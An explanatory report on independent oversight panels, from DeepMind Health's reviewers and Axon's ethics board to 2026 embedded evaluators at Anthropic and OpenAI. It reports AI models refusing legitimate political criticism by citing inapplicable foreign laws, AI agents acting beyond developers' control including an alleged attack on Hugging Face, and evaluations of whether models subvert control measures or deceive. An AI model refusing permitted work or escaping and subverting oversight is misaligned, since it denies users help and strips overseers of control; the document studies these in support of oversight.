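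In July 2026 the Board also published a study of ten AI models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* describes how researchers in Australia asked the models for help with political criticism of various governments, such as protest materials and satire. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech. They often cited those countries' laws as a reason to refuse, although the laws did not apply in Australia. The research was useful, but no AI company had agreed to respond to it, and none had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

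That month, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), made the case for doing so in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They recommend an independent body with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members from around the world and standards that the company cannot change at its convenience. The body would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), argues more generally for independent oversight across the industry. All of these writers work for the Board and are promoting its model at a time when its only funder may leave. Their argument still deserves an answer on its merits, and some of the Board's features would transfer to AI companies much better than others.

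The public reply is the easiest part to copy, because a frontier AI developer could answer every recommendation within 60 days without giving up control over any decision. The developer should also have to publish evidence before anyone counts a recommendation as implemented, because both Meta and the Board have used that word loosely.

Funding a panel through a trust would work for an AI company too. A single payment covering many years would protect the panel's members better than Meta's repeated payments, which make the Board's future depend on the company's decision each time.

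Outside standards are harder to transfer. Human rights law offers a good deal of guidance on whether a chatbot should help someone criticise a government, but much less on how strong the evidence of safety should be before a company releases a model that could help with cyberattacks. Yoshino and Lemos would also accept standards a company has committed to in advance, but these are useful only if the company cannot quietly rewrite them.

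Binding rulings would suit only some of an AI company's decisions. A post is a small, separate item that members can read for themselves, and Meta can restore it at little cost. A suspended account or a chatbot's refusal to answer is fairly similar. The release of a new model is very different, because members would need technical evidence to judge it and the company might lose a great deal of money by obeying. Meta has never given the Board a binding vote on anything comparable, so Meta's good record of compliance is weak evidence of whether an AI company would accept one.

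The Board also gets most of its cases from users who know that Meta has removed their post or ignored their complaint. Nobody outside an AI developer receives a notice when the company shortens a safety test or ignores a warning from its staff. A panel overseeing a developer would have to learn this from the company or its employees. The Board relied on Meta to explain its cross-check program and got a misleading answer.

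## Two early panels at AI companies: DeepMind Health and Axon

Two technology companies set up outside panels before Meta's Oversight Board took its first case. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, appointed independent reviewers in 2016 to examine its work with British hospitals. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. DeepMind's panel ended when the company moved its hospital work to Google, and most members of Axon's board resigned in protest.

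### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind launched its health unit, DeepMind Health, and announced the panel in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff when blood tests suggested that a patient had acute kidney injury, which often causes no early symptoms. Streams used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and no AI, though DeepMind hoped to add AI later. The unit was also researching AI to read eye scans and help plan radiotherapy.

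Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the nine reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported that none of them had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist; and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, whom the others elected as chair.

DeepMind did not pay the reviewers at first. It gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they controlled this budget themselves, as BP's panel at Tangguh did. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference. The reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, which left them free to talk to journalists. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents.

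The reviewers saw DeepMind's unredacted contracts with hospitals and its letters to and from regulators. Huppert recalled in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the reviewers could have any information they wanted except confidential patient data. Few companies have voluntarily given a panel so much access, and even fewer have done so without asking for secrecy. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

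### The audits they commissioned

None of the reviewers could judge the security of DeepMind's systems, so they asked three specialist firms for quotes and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, the firm's analysts examined the app, the connections between DeepMind's systems and others, the servers, and how DeepMind developed its software. They also went into the data centre. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. The panel published the firm's reports in full.

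This was assurance in the strict sense, because DeepMind paid for the audit but did not choose the firm or write its instructions. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit, and it replied that it already knew its software was secure.

The follow-up was less thorough. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) said the company had dealt with the problems and that it saw no need for another security audit that year. But the company's reply, printed just above that statement, listed several fixes as only planned, including one that depended on changes to other people's software. The flaws were minor, so this probably did patients no harm, but the panel treated the company's promise to fix them as if the work were already done. Meta and its Oversight Board later used the word "implemented" in much the same way.

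The panel also hired other experts. Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, reviewed the app's design. The medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for doctors, suggested specialists to assess whether each project would be useful in practice. These specialists were positive about the technology's potential but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce. Simon Denegri of the National Institute for Health Research reviewed the company's dealings with patients and the public.

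### The Royal Free's patient records

The most serious controversy began before the panel existed. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients for testing Streams. The original agreement was between the trust and Google's British subsidiary. *New Scientist* and other media criticised it in 2016, and that November the trust signed a more detailed agreement with DeepMind.

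The reviewers asked Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve whether DeepMind had broken data protection law or breached patients' confidence. This depended largely on whether the company was a data controller, which decides how and why to use personal data, or a data processor, which only handles data on a controller's instructions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor. He found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its contracts with the Royal Free, so any failure to protect patients' data during testing was legally the trust's responsibility.

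On 3 July 2017, days before the panel published this advice, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. It found that the trust had not adequately informed patients that it would use their records in a test. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. Her office asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit.

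Wainman's advice and the ICO's ruling are compatible, because both treated the trust as the controller. The ICO's announcement covered the trust's failings and neither cleared DeepMind nor found against it. But Huppert has since written that the ICO, like Wainman, concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law, and Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the ICO had found against the company.

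The panel reported that DeepMind had probably obeyed the law, but not whether the Royal Free hospital should have sent the records at all. The reviewers had no authority to examine the hospital and did not discuss the transfer with it. Any panel attached to one company can face this problem, because the mistake may lie in that company's arrangement with someone else. The whale panel off Sakhalin had similar trouble with data that Sakhalin Energy shared with Exxon.

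The campaign group medConfidential thought the reviewers had been too easy on DeepMind. The reviewers had called for a new way to test software without compromising confidential patient information, and medConfidential replied that such processes already existed and DeepMind had not used any of them. The reviewers' report gives this objection some support, since they praised DeepMind for later creating simulated patient records for testing. If simulated records were good enough in 2017, DeepMind may not have needed 1.6 million real ones in 2015.

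In some ways, DeepMind criticised itself more than the panel did. The reviewers' only stated concern about the agreement was that it had originally been unclear, which they said the company had since corrected. In its response to the ICO's ruling, DeepMind (2017) said it had been wrong not to publicise the project in 2015 and had not done enough to make patients aware of it.

In 2018 the law firm Linklaters completed the audit and considered the Royal Free's use of Streams lawful, though it identified improvements the trust should make.

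### Questions the panel did not ask

The reviewers could ask DeepMind anything, but they sometimes did not ask obvious questions. At the press briefing on their first report, Burbidge said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and a DeepMind representative then had to explain to Quartz that Streams used no AI. Huppert said at the same briefing that, as he interpreted it, DeepMind had originally intended to use AI on the hospital's data but had stepped back because the data was in poor shape. Burbidge later confirmed, on behalf of the panel, that they had never discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for the Royal Free had changed.

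The company's original intentions mattered because critics suspected that it had wanted the records for AI research and not just for a kidney alert. The panel's nine members were busy and unpaid, and could easily overlook such a question. None of them specialized in data protection, and Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, told Quartz that the panel should have a specialist. The next year the panel added three members, including David Lock, a senior barrister.

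### What the company changed

DeepMind Health responded promptly to the panel's first report. Its *Independent Reviewers* (2017) listed each recommendation and what the company would do about it. The company promised to publish all its future NHS contracts with minimal redactions, as it had already done with several, and accepted most of the panel's advice on engaging with the public.

By the second report, the reviewers thought public engagement had changed more than any other part of the company's work. DeepMind had formed a group of more than 50 patients and carers, held a day-long summit and drafted a set of values with their help. But the reviewers complained that the group was not diverse enough and that paying its members in Marks & Spencer vouchers disadvantaged the poorest most.

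Some of the clearest changes were to Streams itself. In 2017 Hu-Tech recommended a warning for when a phone lost its signal, and DeepMind added one. Hu-Tech also recommended improving a yes-or-no button for clinicians, "Will you see this person". The panel's experts thought the answer could be ambiguous, and DeepMind replaced it with three options. An outsider can match these changes to dated recommendations, although DeepMind might have made them anyway after testing the app with doctors and nurses.

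Other replies did not address the reviewers' concerns. The reviewers had warned that hospitals could use Streams to monitor how quickly individual doctors responded to alerts. DeepMind answered that it had not designed the app for managing performance, but the reviewers were worried about what hospitals could do with the data, regardless of the app's purpose.

The company also agreed to pay the reviewers £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. They had asked for this because the unpaid work was becoming unsustainable, especially for members whose employers would not donate their time. The same settlement gave a DeepMind executive the final say on new members and required the panel to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. The notice period was reasonable, since it gave the company time to correct errors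 and reply. The veto over new members was more worrying, because a company that can reject nominees can make the panel less critical over time without dismissing anyone.

### The business model, and the end of the panel

In 2018 the reviewers examined how DeepMind Health would make money. They had seen no plan to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted how DeepMind could use the data. But the company had not settled its business model, and the reviewers warned that the public would suspect a hidden agenda if the company kept quiet about it. They also worried that hospitals might become so dependent on DeepMind's software that they could not afford to leave.

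The reviewers then asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told the health unit to break one of its promises. Many of the unit's commitments went beyond what the law required, so new managers or owners could drop them. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind Health look for ways to make such commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

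The company's reply was much less substantial than the previous year's. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) said DeepMind was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He also promised more clarity about the contracts that bound the company to follow hospitals' instructions on data. He did not explain how DeepMind would protect promises that were not in any contract.

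Five months later, the company announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) said the move would bring the app to more people and that hospitals would keep control of patient data. It did not mention the panel. A company spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the panel had been a governance structure for a British company and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. The newspaper reported that DeepMind would wind the panel up (reprinted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*).

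The reviewers had drawn up 12 principles, including transparency, reasonable profit and privacy protection, and DeepMind had agreed to let them judge it against these every year. The panel closed before its next annual report was due. Huppert wrote that neither of the teams that took over the unit's work had used an equivalent approach. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done, which put one of DeepMind's clearest commitments to the panel in doubt.

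There is no evidence that Google moved the team to escape scrutiny, and it had good commercial reasons to put its health projects under one management. But this makes the weakness more serious, because a panel can disappear in an ordinary reorganisation even if nobody is hostile to it. DeepMind needed nobody's permission to close its panel, whereas Sakhalin Energy needed its lenders' agreement to close the whale panel, and Danone's board needed a shareholder vote to remove the company's mission.

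The hospitals were in a stronger position than the panel because they had contracts. In September 2019 five NHS trusts, including the Royal Free, signed agreements with Google to replace those with DeepMind, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). The trusts could have made keeping the panel a condition of signing, though there is no sign that they tried. Julia Powles, a critic of the original deal, told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had spent two years promising never to connect people's health data with Google, and that the promise was meaningless without a contract. Huppert was less worried, noting that the hospitals still strictly controlled the data.

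Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust reported in *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care* that Google planned to retire the Streams app and that the trust would stop using it in July 2021.

#### Free to speak, but not told everything

Huppert called the panel an excellent experiment with mixed results. He thought it had led to several improvements in how the company operated but had not shown the public that DeepMind deserved trust. Journalists were used to companies cleaning up "independent" reports before release, so they tended to treat any criticism as a hint of something much worse. He also asked why the public should have accepted being represented by nine people the company had chosen.

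He described another difficulty that could affect any panel at a subsidiary. The reviewers had a right to information held by DeepMind Health, but Alphabet, which would decide the panel's future, would share its own plans only with people who had signed non-disclosure agreements. The reviewers had not signed any, so they were free to speak, but nobody could tell them about Alphabet's decisions.

A confidentiality agreement covering Alphabet's plans might have solved part of the problem, provided the panel kept the right to publish its conclusions. The reviewers would still have needed a right to ask Alphabet questions, because otherwise they could have signed the agreement and learned nothing.

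### Google's council and the choice of members

A few months after closing DeepMind's panel, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times a year to discuss concerns about its AI work. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* reports that nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, partly because of her comments about trans people. Another member had already resigned, and the choice of a drone company executive had revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). In KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, Joanna Bryson, a self-described liberal on the council, defended its political mix. Axios' *Google ends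 controversial AI advisory board* (2019) reports that Google ended the council about a week after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended in "the current environment". Bryson was right that a panel should include people who disagree, but Google had chosen every member itself and had no fair process to point to when employees objected. If outside organisations had nominated the members under published criteria, some employees would still have opposed James, but Google could have defended the selection method rather than each member.

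### Axon accepts advice on face recognition

Axon's board was purely advisory. Its members were experts in technology, policing and privacy, and its chair, Barry Friedman, had founded the Policing Project at New York University's law school. Axon had agreed to operating principles that required it to consult the board about matters like new weapons before making them public.

In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on police body cameras. Such a camera could let an officer identify everyone in a crowd, and a mistaken match could lead an officer to stop or arrest the wrong person. The board did not think the technology was reliable enough to justify its use, and was concerned that it worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon agreed not to sell it on its cameras for the time being.

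This decision concerned a product, not just disclosure, so it is better evidence of influence than most of the advice given to Nike or Shell. But accepting the board's advice cost Axon fairly little, because the company was not giving up an existing source of income. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have launched the feature without the board.

Axon had not promised to stay out of face recognition permanently. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Most of the people who were on the board in early 2022 had left more than three years earlier.

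### The drone vote and the resignations

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot of Taser-equipped drones. Police would have used them only when a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to the members' statement quoted by AI News.

A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far bigger project to develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other possible targets, with cameras sending live video. Fortune (2022) reported that an operator could ram the drone into an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued that the only answer to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that the country needed something better.

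Friedman told the website The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board. The departing members said in Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) that the announcement had bypassed Axon's commitment to consult them. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), they had pleaded with the company to pull back, and many believed it was "trading on the tragedy" of the two shootings. Smith rejected the accusation and said the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

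On 6 June 2022, less than a week after the announcement, nine members resigned. Most reports give the board 12 members, which fits the 8–4 vote against the pilot, though Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives 13. If all nine had voted, at least one of them had supported the pilot. This suggests that the members objected to how Axon had treated them as well as to the drone. In their joint letter, they said they had always known they were only advisers and had seen the company reject their advice before, but could not accept it rushing ahead like this.

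Axon paused the project at about the same time and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with its commitment to consult, since Axon could have started the conversation with its own board. Smith had also told the Associated Press the week before that he was pressing ahead.

Axon's pause on Taser-armed drones did not necessarily end the project. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon had since bought a company that makes military drones. The purchase shows that Axon was still investing in drones a year after the dispute. It does not prove that Axon planned to put Tasers on them, because police also use unarmed drones to look inside buildings.

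### What resignation can achieve, and what it costs

The resignations probably did more to stop the drone project than the vote. Axon announced the project despite the board's 8–4 vote against a much smaller version, but it could not easily defend a new weapon for use in schools while most of its own ethics advisers were publicly condemning it. Other people also criticised the plan, so the resignations may have been only one reason for the pause.

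The members had this leverage because they were well known in their fields, left together, and published their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), and because the drone was already in the news. A single member who leaves quietly over an unannounced product can expect much less attention. Areva's panel was anonymous, so the public might not even have noticed a resignation.

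Members who can publish their criticism have less need to resign. DeepMind's reviewers were free to tell a journalist that the company had ignored them, and could do so again the next year. A resignation usually works only once, because the company can then replace its strongest critics with people it finds easier to work with.

Members who resign also give up their access to the company. In their statement, the nine wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions. By leaving, they lost the chance to influence other decisions, and they could no longer ask the company whether the pause was real or what it planned to do with its new drone business. Former members later published a report on the dispute, but as outsiders they had no right to further information from Axon.

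Staying would also have had a drawback, because Axon could have kept presenting the nine as evidence that it took ethics seriously, even after breaking its commitment to consult them. By leaving, they at least let police forces and the public know that this was no longer true.

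## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside specialists work inside their companies. These specialists are technical assessors rather than stakeholder panels, but their contracts are the best current evidence of what access a frontier AI developer will grant outsiders, and on what conditions.

The agreements followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted beyond their developers' control. In the most famous incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

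### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to bring independent evaluators into the companies, with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day.

Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI then published seven principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI also wanted developers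 to be able to protect sensitive information. Developers and evaluators could easily disagree about what to withhold, because the details that show how risky a model is may also be trade secrets.

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than what Altman had promised, since a company can hire an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

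### What short reviews could find

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had reviewed evidence from both companies before any of its staff began working inside them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, along with a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. They tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, since readers could not check that evidence themselves.

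METR's review of the Hugging Face attack was more hurried. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, from another nonprofit, at first had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

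The reviewers were frank about this, but six days is very little time for such an investigation, and it covered a single incident that OpenAI already knew about. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, reviewing incidents one at a time would leave out most of what an outsider needs to know.

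Testing a finished model has a different weakness. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers use their models internally long before releasing them. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because an outsider who receives only the finished model cannot find out how the company monitored it during training.

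### The negotiations over editorial control

In October Reuters reported that the companies' private demands conflicted with their public promises. Two people familiar with the discussions said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

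Both companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. This ban would protect secrets but make it harder to compare developers, just as confidentiality agreements made comparison harder for the English water groups.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

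Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the replies do not contradict them on every point. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a clause depends almost entirely on who decides what is confidential.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

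Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR's employees can see far more than any panel in the earlier cases could, except possibly DeepMind's reviewers.

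The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR also keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects do not see what the six are doing.

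Such precautions are reasonable because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets will be an attractive target. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. Readers of Nike's or Shell's panel statements had no comparable way to learn about material a company had withheld.

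Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
3. The third level, METR's, combines employee-like access with similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period makes sense for an evaluator that has not handled such sensitive material before. But it also means SecureBio has to keep Anthropic's approval while deciding how critical to be, much like a member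 of a French mission committee who hopes to be reappointed.

### Independence and money

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. First-level evaluators lack the freedom to publish, because Anthropic must approve their reports.

The company compares its arrangement to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has no legal obligation to let it stay.

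METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It can therefore pay its staff properly, whereas DeepMind's unpaid reviewers found their work unsustainable after a year. But developers give METR free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This access is probably more valuable to METR than a fee would be, because it could not do this work without it. METR therefore has some reason to avoid a lasting quarrel with the developers.

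A more familiar problem is that an evaluator may depend financially on the company it evaluates. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and is paying for the work. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture and Anthropic had also announced a partnership in December 2025, in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its people on Claude, Anthropic's model, and help large organisations adopt it.

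In Anthropic's defence, companies routinely pay their own auditors, and Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract will hardly make it dependent. The partnership is harder to defend, because a finding that made customers nervous about Claude could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee, and the people at Faculty will know this. Lafarge's panel had the same problem with charities that were also the company's partners, and disclosing the conflict did not remove it.

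### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said they would have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needed. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

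Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. In a process close to what accountants call assurance, they will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

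Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower job. For six weeks from early December, its staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and office space. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

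METR's agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for successful results.) METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI says the two have also "preliminarily agreed" to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the company's monitoring. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the work is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". In that proposal, from October, METR said evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

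The fourth company, Goodfire, studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, and he cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A service whose main customer is the developer is closer to consultancy than to outside oversight, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

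Three of the agreements can be compared closely.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way by mid-October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Outside staff | Six METR employees | Six Apollo employees | Transluce employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with some exclusions | Agreed models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
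| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | No interviews among the access it lists |
| Publication | METR's own findings, with no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | A report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
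| Right to disclose limits | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain how redactions and missing statements affect its conclusions | Can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

### How a finding reaches the public under Apollo's terms

If an OpenAI employee told Apollo's team that a monitoring system had failed for a week during a training run, that information would have to pass through several stages before the public could read it.

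1. **Scope.** The failure must concern one of the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold records because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
2. **The conversation.** If OpenAI has approved the employee as a contact, Apollo can discuss the failure freely. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.
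3. **Attestation.** Apollo cannot publish something just because an employee said it. OpenAI must first confirm it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo must establish it independently, for example by finding the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
4. **Redaction.** OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect what they are able to judge.
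5. **Publication.** Apollo publishes its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

Attestation has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and OpenAI can later be held to a formal statement. In this example Apollo would probably not need one, because a week without monitoring should show up in the records.

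The rule is more troubling when there are no records. If an employee says a manager ignored a warning in a meeting, Apollo may have no other way to prove it. Apollo could then publish only that OpenAI had declined an attestation, and readers would not learn about the warning.

The approved list could have a worse effect, because an employee with something uncomfortable to report may not want the company to know about it. Only a whistleblower's documents corrected the misleading answer Meta gave its Oversight Board about cross-check. An OpenAI employee outside the list who wanted to correct such an answer would have to accept that Apollo would tell the company before the employee could talk to it properly. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

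#### Whether OpenAI has a veto

The terms do not give OpenAI a veto over the evaluators' conclusions. Transluce states that it "has editorial control over our report", and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. Some press coverage nonetheless gives the impression that OpenAI can block whatever it dislikes. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright (as the article discloses), says that the company has "final say on much of what is being investigated", which is largely fair as a description of the scope.

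A company that controls which evidence is published can still come close to vetoing a report. Transluce's terms let OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company that used this clause freely could remove all the evidence for a report's conclusions. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which should discourage abuse, but readers would still have to trust Transluce about evidence they couldn't see.

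The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its public report will not include what it finds there. This removes much of the reason for working inside the company, since problems can arise long before a model's release.

However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a body outside management, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Few of the English water groups had a comparable route written into their terms.

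### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI had not delivered the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story.

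OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request a statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

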